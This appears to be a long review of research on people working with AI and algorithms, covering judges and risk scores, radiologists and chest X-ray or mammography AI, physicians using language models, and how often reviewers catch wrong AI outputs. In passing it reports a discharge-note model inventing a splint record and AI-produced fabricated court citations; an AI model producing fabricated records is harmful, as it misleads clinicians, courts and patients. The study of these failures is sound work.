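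The selective-outcome problem probably makes this motive stronger. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation may see that person's next crime in the news, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. She can therefore jail people unnecessarily at little risk to her reputation.

Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it.

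### Hiring, medicine and college admissions

Studies outside the courts have mixed results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found, according to Angelova and colleagues, that managers who overruled hiring recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. Better hires would be more likely if their overrides had mostly rested on real insight into applicants. The bail study found no such link between how often judges overruled the score and how well they did, so the number of overrides may be a poor measure of their quality.

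Angelova and colleagues also cite two studies of doctors. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, could not be justified by measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment. They also found that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that physicians and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Expertise might explain this, because physicians have a strong reason to get their own and their relatives' treatment right, but the finding doesn't show that they chose better treatment.

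Some field studies are more favourable to experts. Child-welfare workers followed a risk score less often when it was wrong. In a trial of student advising at Georgia State University, about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. Lee and colleagues describe both studies as signs that professional judgement can correct an algorithm.

Their own experiment tested whether a score's arbitrary features carry over into experts' decisions. Two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores, and which one an institution uses may be an accident of how the model was built. The researchers trained two models to predict admission to a selective American university, one on the 2020–21 admissions round and the other on that round and the one before. The models performed about equally well overall, but for 73% of applicants, the two scores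 fell in different tenths of the scale.

In the 2021–22 round, admissions officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications, and didn't know which model it came from. If they relied heavily on the score, applicants should have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher one. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened.

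Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when the officers saw the lower score, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that the officers don't simply follow the score, but a smaller influence could still matter to applicants.

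It also can't show whether the officers used the scores well. The officers may have ignored the scores, which would protect applicants from the model's errors but also waste any useful information. Or they may have relied on the scores while discounting small differences. The university used the score only to direct attention to strong applications, so rejecting an applicant with a high score wasn't really an override.

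### Telling useful overrides from harmful ones

An expert usually can't tell from how sure she feels whether an override is a good one. The judges who turned strict after hearing about an unrelated violent crime presumably thought they were responding to the defendants. A better sign is that she can name a fact the rule doesn't include, such as the broken leg. But that isn't enough, because a missing telephone number was also such a fact and was of little use.

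When experts overrule a rule because of a fact it leaves out, an institution can check whether that fact matters if the experts record their reasons before the outcome is known. For example, a court can check whether defendants with no telephone number missed court more often than others with the same score. If they did, someone could add that fact to the rule, as Dawes and colleagues would advise, and if they didn't, judges should stop using it. In the Dutch trial of the HEART score, physicians gave no reason for more than half of their overrides, so those overrides can't be checked this way.

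Reviewers' consistency is also worth testing. If a reviewer overrules a recommendation on Monday and accepts the same one on Thursday, at least one of the decisions is wrong, unless something relevant has changed. An institution can check for such reversals by mixing a few old cases into a reviewer's work, without waiting for their outcomes.

Another option is to let only the best people override the rule. The stability of the judges' results suggests that this could work, but finding those people is difficult. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city averaged about 600 cases each, and the estimates were still too noisy to identify the best 10% reliably. Choosing judges by experience wouldn't have identified them either. A hospital department with a handful of reviewers and few known outcomes would be even less likely to identify its best ones.

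## Do experts with AI do better than the AI alone?

The judges who overruled a risk score mostly did worse than the score would have done. Most experts who use AI, though, consider both the case and the AI's answer before deciding, rather than simply overruling it. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether they are compared with experts working alone or with the AI alone. Suppose a physician alone diagnoses 70% of patients correctly, an AI system alone gets 85%, and the physician gets 78% when she can see the system's answers. Her accuracy has improved by eight percentage points, but it is still seven points below the AI's.

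A hospital that will have a physician decide in any case needs to know only whether physicians do better with the AI than without it. If it could lawfully let the AI decide, it also needs to know whether physicians with the AI do better than the AI alone. Either comparison is fair only if the physicians see the AI's ordinary output, with its usual errors, and not errors that researchers planted to see who would notice.

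### A hundred experiments pooled

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI on the same task. Many had several conditions, so there were 370 results. To make these comparable, the paper converted each one to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

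People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random person with the AI would outscore a random person without it about 67% of the time. However, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The second average mixes two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, people working with the AI did better than either, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, people working with it scored 0.54 below the AI but 0.74 above people alone. Very roughly, working with a better AI closed a little more than half of the gap between people and the AI.

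One experiment in the collection tested people on several tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. A person who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would be right whenever at least one was correct. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, that would be about 88% of the time for reviews and 95% for birds. People using the AI fell about 19 percentage points short of that limit on reviews and 5 points short on birds.

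Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Berger and colleagues compared stronger and weaker people at the same tasks and found no systematic difference in how they used advice. A simpler explanation is that people favour their own answers, so they do worse with a better AI than it would do alone. That explains only half of the pattern, because it can't account for people with the AI identifying birds better than either did alone.

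The baseline in these comparisons is also slightly too high, because it is the higher of the person's and the AI's scores. When the two are nearly equal, which one scores higher is partly luck. This might explain a little of the average shortfall, but probably not a gap of 0.54.

The sample leaves out much of what people now do with AI. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of answers, and on those the combination lost 0.27. Only 34 results came from open-ended tasks, such as producing a text or an image. The combination gained 0.19 on those, though chance could explain the gain. A physician who edits an AI's note is doing some of both kinds of task. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the work. Because every experiment had to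 test people and AI separately, the sample also omits tasks that neither could do alone. The results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result at any particular hospital.

The people in these experiments also had little chance to get used to the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same 74 papers, found that most overlooked ways of helping people learn, such as telling them which answers were right. There is tentative evidence that studies that gave this feedback had better results, but they may have differed from the others in other ways.

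Most of the systems in the 2024 collection were not generative AI, so its findings could be out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI only, on an almost entirely different set of studies. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data, and by October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Only 171 results, about 9%, allowed a comparison with the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

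That shortfall looks larger than the 2024 figure of 0.23, but the margins of error overlap. Even if it is larger, people haven't necessarily become worse at using AI. As AI systems improve, they outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks human involvement has tended to lower performance.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the 2026 analysis, so the agents may have extracted some numbers wrongly. The agents also included only peer-reviewed papers, which probably lag well behind the newest models. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone in this analysis, but made no significant difference in the 2024 synthesis. Results on both comparisons were better where people and AI had divided the work, though nobody has shown that the division caused the improvement.

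### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to find out why people who work with an AI that is better than they are do worse than the AI alone, which averages over hundreds of tasks can't show. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several conditions.

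The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with CheXpert's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability that a condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most radiologists worked under all four arrangements, with different patients in each. A smaller group read the same patients' X-rays under each arrangement, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's predictions.

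Few of these conditions have a definitive test, so the reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. "Accurate" therefore means close to that average opinion. The main findings were the same under several other reference standards.

CheXpert alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' own predictions 18% closer to CheXpert's, but on average did not make them more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%. Some of that gain may come from the reference standard, because the panel that set it had read the same histories.

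The radiologists therefore seem to have had useful private information, as people who want experts to make the final decision would expect. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of the radiologists' judgements and CheXpert's would have an AUC of 0.88. It would correctly rank only three more pairs in every hundred than the AI alone would.

The average barely changed because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with CheXpert's predictions when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the probability fell in the middle of the range. Someone who weighed evidence correctly could disregard an unhelpful prediction, so seeing it wouldn't make her worse on average. The radiologists must therefore have been misusing some of the predictions.

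To work out how, the researchers fitted a formula to the radiologists' answers. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

**log-odds with AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds without AI**

Someone who weighed the two correctly would have a 1 in both places. The 0.26 means the radiologists underused the AI's evidence, giving it about a quarter of its full weight. They also seem to have treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, since the formula fits best under that assumption. This was a second error because CheXpert and the radiologist use the same X-ray, so she has already taken account of much of what its prediction reflects.

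Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance that a particular patient has it, then sees that the AI's figure is 30%. Because 30% is higher than 10%, it looks like further evidence for the condition, so by the formula she raises her estimate to about 50%. But the AI's figure comes from the same image and is lower than hers, so she should probably have lowered her estimate. The radiologists did make this mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own on average, whereas correct use would have lowered it.

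The researchers sorted the readings by how someone who ignored the overlap would react to the AI's prediction. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's yes-or-no answer.

| Expected reaction to the AI's prediction | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| In the right direction, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
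| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero. Underuse of the AI alone would not have produced this pattern, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still improves. Underuse may even have limited the damage. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

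Other evidence makes this account of the radiologists' reasoning less certain than the finding that CheXpert didn't help on average. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested the same kind of formula on 377 US residents who judged from photographs whether people were over 21. Two rival models predicted their answers better. The formula implies that nearly certain people will change their estimates only a little, but the participants changed theirs most when the AI contradicted a near-certain guess. They were lay people who saw a recommendation without a probability, so the radiologists may reason differently.

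### Giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues propose assigning most cases to either the AI or a radiologist working alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. When CheXpert predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than radiologists were with its help. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than CheXpert. The researchers calculated this advice directly from the readings, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

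The researchers calculated the costs for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing a case does less than $100 of harm, the AI should decide almost everything. If a miss is very harmful, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This would save about $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read every X-ray, and would also bring decisions closer to the panel's. If radiologists used the predictions correctly, far more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

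*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found a similar result in fact-checking. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. It also showed them the AI's prediction, but this added negligible benefit. People made less effort when the AI was confident, and they underused its predictions mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement.

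Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the radiology researchers, argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial written with the physician Eric Topol. In the RSNA's announcement of the editorial, Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, object that automating the easy cases leaves physicians with only the hardest ones and erodes their skills. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators. Toma and Yusupov argue this without measuring it, but the radiology experiment can't rule it out, because its participants read an ordinary mix of cases over a short period. A radiologist who knows that she receives only the cases the AI couldn't settle may read them differently, and after five years she may lose her sense of what a normal chest looks like. The calculation also treats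 each condition separately, although one X-ray can show several.

### Physicians and language models

Physicians can read a language model's reasons and ask it follow-up questions, so they might find it easier to use well than CheXpert, which outputs a list of numbers. The trials only partly support this.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier trials, neither of which found that physicians with a language model did better than the model alone. Both trials compared physicians who had the model with physicians who had only conventional resources. In the first, which tested 50 physicians on diagnosis, those with the model did not do significantly better than those without it, even though the model did better alone. In the second, which covered treatment decisions that involved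 weighing risks, physicians with the model did significantly better than those without it, but no better than the model alone.

One possible reason is that physicians stick to their first answer, which Goh and colleagues tested in a trial. Each of 50 physicians watched a video of the same chest-pain case, answered four multiple-choice questions, and could then change each answer after consulting GPT-4. For two questions they read a response that the researchers had prepared in 2023, and for the other two they could ask the model their own questions. The actor playing the patient was either a white man or a Black woman, because the researchers were also looking for bias. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

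Much of the gain came from the first question, about what to do with the patient immediately. The correct answer was a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Only 12% chose this at first, while 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days. Many of them changed their answers because of GPT-4's response.

These physicians were willing to take advice, but the trial doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, so it could have agreed with a physician who had wrongly chosen that test. The trial also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

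GPT-4 also had an advantage over the physicians. It couldn't read the ECG, so the researchers described the abnormality in words, while the physicians had to spot it on the tracing. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the patient's HEART score would have been in the middle band either way. But naming the abnormality could have made the danger more obvious.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about current models. A stronger model would probably raise the scores of the physicians who use it, but it would also score higher on its own.

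### Physicians who start from the AI's draft

The physicians in the chest-pain trial gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In Google's study of g-AMIE, by Vedadi and colleagues, the overseeing physicians began with a finished note and a transcript. They had at least five years' experience and had supervised others in practice. They also reviewed notes by early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who, like the AI, could not give the patient a diagnosis or treatment advice during the interview.

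The final decisions were better when the draft came from g-AMIE than when it came from a clinician. This compares supervised AI with supervised clinicians, so it doesn't show whether an overseer decides better with g-AMIE than she would after seeing the patient herself. Graders judged that the overseers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better.

The overseers did have some errors to find. For example, one of g-AMIE's notes fell short of the expected standard because it did not mention that the patient might need hospital care.

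Oversight also took less of a physician's time than a full consultation. But Vedadi and colleagues got their consultation times from earlier research, so they didn't compare the same physicians on the same cases. The saving also excludes time spent on any follow-up consultations that an overseer requests.

Vedadi and colleagues think their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because its set-up doesn't match existing practice. Physicians rarely interview patients by text and can usually discuss a diagnosis as they go. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians on many measures, perhaps because they had more years of practice and were more used to such restricted interviews. If familiarity made that much difference, some of g-AMIE's lead may also come from the format.

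### Mammograms in Sweden

The most favourable evidence for experts with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. When AI was used, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

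The researchers then waited two years to see which cancers the screening had missed. An interval cancer is one found after a normal result and before the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and it succeeded. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

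Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% for two experts working without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity is a real gain, but it is hard to interpret. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards in the AI group. Two random groups of the same size should have had about the same number of cancers. The remaining 65 or so may be cancers that will appear in the other group at a later screening, in which case finding them early could help. Some may also be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding these raises sensitivity too. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, though chance could produce a difference of that size.

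Radiologists with AI therefore did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it, while making 44% fewer readings. One reason may be that the AI did a different part of the work, deciding when a second reader was needed, which would fit the pooled experiments. Another may be that a mark on an image shows the radiologist where to look, while a bare probability of 30% doesn't. Colonoscopy may be similar, since Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 trials in which AI-assisted examinations revealed more polyps than conventional ones. MASAI didn't test either explanation directly, because it evaluated the whole arrangement at once.

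MASAI also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. To find out, researchers could set the software to recall 1.5% of healthy women, as the radiologists did, and count how many cancers it would have caught. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a risk score this way, holding both to the same release rate.

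## How often reviewers catch wrong AI outputs

The Swedish trial showed how well radiologists and software did together, but not how often the radiologists corrected the software's mistakes. To measure that, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. Occasionally, a system in real use malfunctions and there is a record of what it should have produced.

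A reviewer who accepts a wrong AI output might have got the case wrong without the AI. To find out whether the AI misled her, researchers need to know how people do on the same cases unaided, and several of the best-known studies didn't measure this.

### False suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

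According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years' experience. The first two rows of the table are the study's results, and the last two follow from them.

| | Inexperienced (11) | Moderately experienced (11) | Very experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
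| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Overall, with 30% of suggestions wrong | 61.7% | 64.4% | 71.3% |
| Overall, if 2% of suggestions were wrong | 78.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% |

The suggestions for the 40 images were right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. The inexperienced ones would have scored eight points higher if they had copied every suggestion.

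Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that a 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. If 2% of the suggestions were wrong, the errors would lower even the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by only about one percentage point. But the suggestions alone would then be 98% accurate, and review by any of the groups would lower that accuracy by at least 16 percentage points.

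The 2% figures are based on the assumption that radiologists would correct the same share of wrong suggestions, and depart from the same share of right ones, however rare errors were. Both shares would probably change as the system improved.

The inexperienced radiologists gave the right category to 19.8% of the images with wrong suggestions and the wrong category to 20.3% of those with right ones. They may have noticed more errors than they corrected, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category. The similar rates therefore don't prove that they couldn't tell wrong suggestions from right ones. The very experienced radiologists could tell some of them apart, since they corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and changed only 17.7% of the right ones.

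### The same images without AI

The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw an AI suggestion with every reading, so the experiment can't show how many of their mistakes they would have made without one. Two smaller imaging studies provide evidence on this question.

In the first study, which Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking recorded fewer and shorter looks when the AI had missed a cancer. The readers, who didn't know that the AI was wrong in those cases, may have searched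 less because nothing on the screen drew their attention to the cancer.

The other study concerned the opposite error, in which the AI marks something harmless. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features that resemble aneurysms, such as a widening where a small artery branches off. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI, but only 23.3% of the time with the false markings. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

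The very experienced readers' catch rate of 63% is no sign of automation bias, because they did just as well without the AI. The same catch rate among readers who scored 90% alone would mean that the AI was misleading them. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings, and the mammogram study had only ten readers, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. But both studies compared each person's judgements of the same images with and without AI, so they are better evidence than the larger experiment that a wrong AI output can lead readers to misjudge images they would otherwise get right.

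Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so the effect may have little to do with AI.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also had a group without AI, and wrote questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI answered more questions than those without it, but were correct about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. Hardly any of them said "I don't know", even when the advice appeared without their asking for it. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people follow the advice less and say "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

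This matters for review because "I don't know" is often the right response to a doubtful output. A physician who is unsure about an AI's note can ask for a follow-up consultation, but she won't if the note has made her feel sure. The experiment exaggerates the problem in one respect, because its AI was always wrong on the chosen questions and so gave people no benefit to offset the harm.

### Physicians who could consult ChatGPT

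Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

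Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (margin of error 8.3 to 19.7).

Both groups had AI advice, and the control group's advice was correct. The trial therefore shows how much worse physicians do with flawed advice than with correct advice, but not how either group compares with physicians working alone. The results are consistent with unaided physicians scoring 75%, in which case correct advice raised scores by about ten points and flawed advice lowered them by less than two. They are also consistent with unaided physicians scoring 85%, in which case correct advice did not help and flawed advice lowered scores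 by nearly 12 points.

The trial allows a rough estimate of the catch rate. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group given errors must have been right about 62% of the time on the cases containing them. Using the study's adjusted difference of 18.3 points instead gives about 54%.

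Even the lower figure is probably too high, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. Some of the correct diagnoses will have come from physicians who never saw ChatGPT's error and so couldn't have caught it. But the estimate could also be too low if physicians who noticed one error stopped trusting the good recommendations as well.

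### Drafted replies and medical notes

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied how 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area handled AI-drafted replies to patients. Each physician received 18 invented patient messages with draft replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated responses containing four errors. On average, a physician caught about one third of the errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

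Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. For every error, at least four other physicians edited the draft but left the error in place. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the physician checked the draft.

The errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Only five physicians noticed the last error. The advice might have been good for a child with a stomach virus, so a physician would have found little wrong with the draft unless she also read the message and made the diagnosis herself.

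After the exercise, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, though all but one had just sent a patient at least one faulty reply. Their opinion of the system therefore can't replace measuring how well they check it. No one wrote replies from scratch for comparison, and some of the physicians might have given outdated vaccination advice even without the drafts.

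In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians used a system called Y-KNOT-EDN to help write discharge notes. An audit of 50 of its drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced physician did not.

The same audit found six drafts that left something out. The physicians had written 36 notes by hand for these cases, and 21 of them left out the same item as the draft. The researchers inferred that the missing details were probably unimportant. Without this comparison with unaided work, these omissions would all have counted as the system's failures.

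Review also reduces errors in notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people had checked the notes. People may find so many of these errors because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. A language model's mistakes tend to be more fluent, which may make them harder to notice.

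### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from the malfunction of a risk score that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016 for calls about possible child abuse or neglect. Hotline workers decide whether each call needs an investigation. The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects the chance that a child will be removed from home or that someone will call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

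The county later discovered that the software had been retrieving some information incorrectly, often recording a zero where a family had a history. Workers had therefore seen some wrong scores, though most were right or nearly right. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

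Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, hotline workers sent nearly 60% for investigation when the true score was higher than displayed, and around 30% otherwise. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of those with wrongly low scores, but only 15% of the rest, so the hotline workers' extra suspicion seems justified.

The reviewers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to close, and 57% of those that the software had flagged by mistake. At other scores, the researchers found no clear difference in how often reviewers investigated overestimated and correctly scored cases. This caution is understandable when a mistake could leave a child in danger. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland in which judges discounted sentencing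 recommendations that clerical errors had made too harsh, but tended to follow those that errors had made too lenient for violent offences.

The workers had information that the faulty score didn't reflect. They had heard whatever the caller said about the child's immediate situation, and they could look up the family in the county's records, which still showed the correct history where the software had read zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to use the records without it.

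This was an unusually favourable test, because the software had calculated the wrong scores from wrong inputs and the workers could see the correct inputs. If the inputs had been correct and the model's prediction mistaken, looking at the records might not have helped. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city who did worse than a risk score mostly faced the second kind of error, and they had only a short written report.

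One result may also overstate how well workers caught wrong scores. Among families whose true risk of removal was 18 or more, workers were about equally likely to investigate whatever score they saw. Yet introducing the tool had raised the investigation rate for such families from 58% to 71%, so workers were clearly paying attention to the scores. Perhaps the fault was more common in cases where the danger was obvious from the call. The study can't rule this out because it examined past decisions.

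### Translation, code and court filings

Post-editors, who correct machine translations, usually have the original text beside the translation. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared professional translators with experts in natural language processing on specialised texts. The catch rates can be calculated from its counts.

| | NLP experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translation | 353 | 358 |
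| Corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left as they were | 68 | 131 |
| New errors added to correct text | 33 | 26 |

Both groups corrected far more errors than they added, so their review improved the translations. When they changed a wrong passage, they got it right 89% and 85% of the time. Most of the remaining errors were ones they had left alone, particularly among the translators. They either didn't notice these errors or didn't think them worth changing. The counts don't give a false-change rate, because they leave out the correct passages that nobody changed.

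Programmers can sometimes find out that an output is wrong by running tests. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland in the second half of 2025. The students described a program in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the program worked, the researchers' software usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. In one example, a sorting program started a loop at the wrong position. The students then ran the program against a set of tests and saw any that failed.

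Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt when the bug was planted than when the failure came from their own badly worded request. They also more often edited the code directly instead of asking for a new version. The tests had already revealed that something was wrong, so these results don't measure how often students catch errors themselves. But they suggest that small errors in plausible code are manageable once somebody knows they are there. Pădurean and colleagues note that when no test fails, students often hand in AI-written code almost unchanged.

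Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year. These citations reached judges even though an invented case should be one of the easiest errors to catch, because a search in a legal database will show that it doesn't exist. Some of the filings came from people without a lawyer, who may have no access to commercial databases. We can't calculate the catch rate from this count, because nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing.

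Software could do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 short legal excerpts and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5, taking an average of 15 steps per excerpt, flagged 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of its flags that were right, was 55.0%. If both numbers come from the same counts, about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. A lawyer who used it would still have to review its output.

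### Which errors reviewers catch

The rates in these studies range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths.

| Wrong output | What the reviewer had to check it against | Correct after review | Correct unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category for a mammogram | The image | 20% to 46% | Not measured |
| Harmless artery marked as an aneurysm | The scan | 23% to 63% | 60% to 63% |
| Faulty reply to a patient | The patient's message | About 33% | Not measured |
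| Cancer left unmarked on a mammogram | The image | 39% | 71% |
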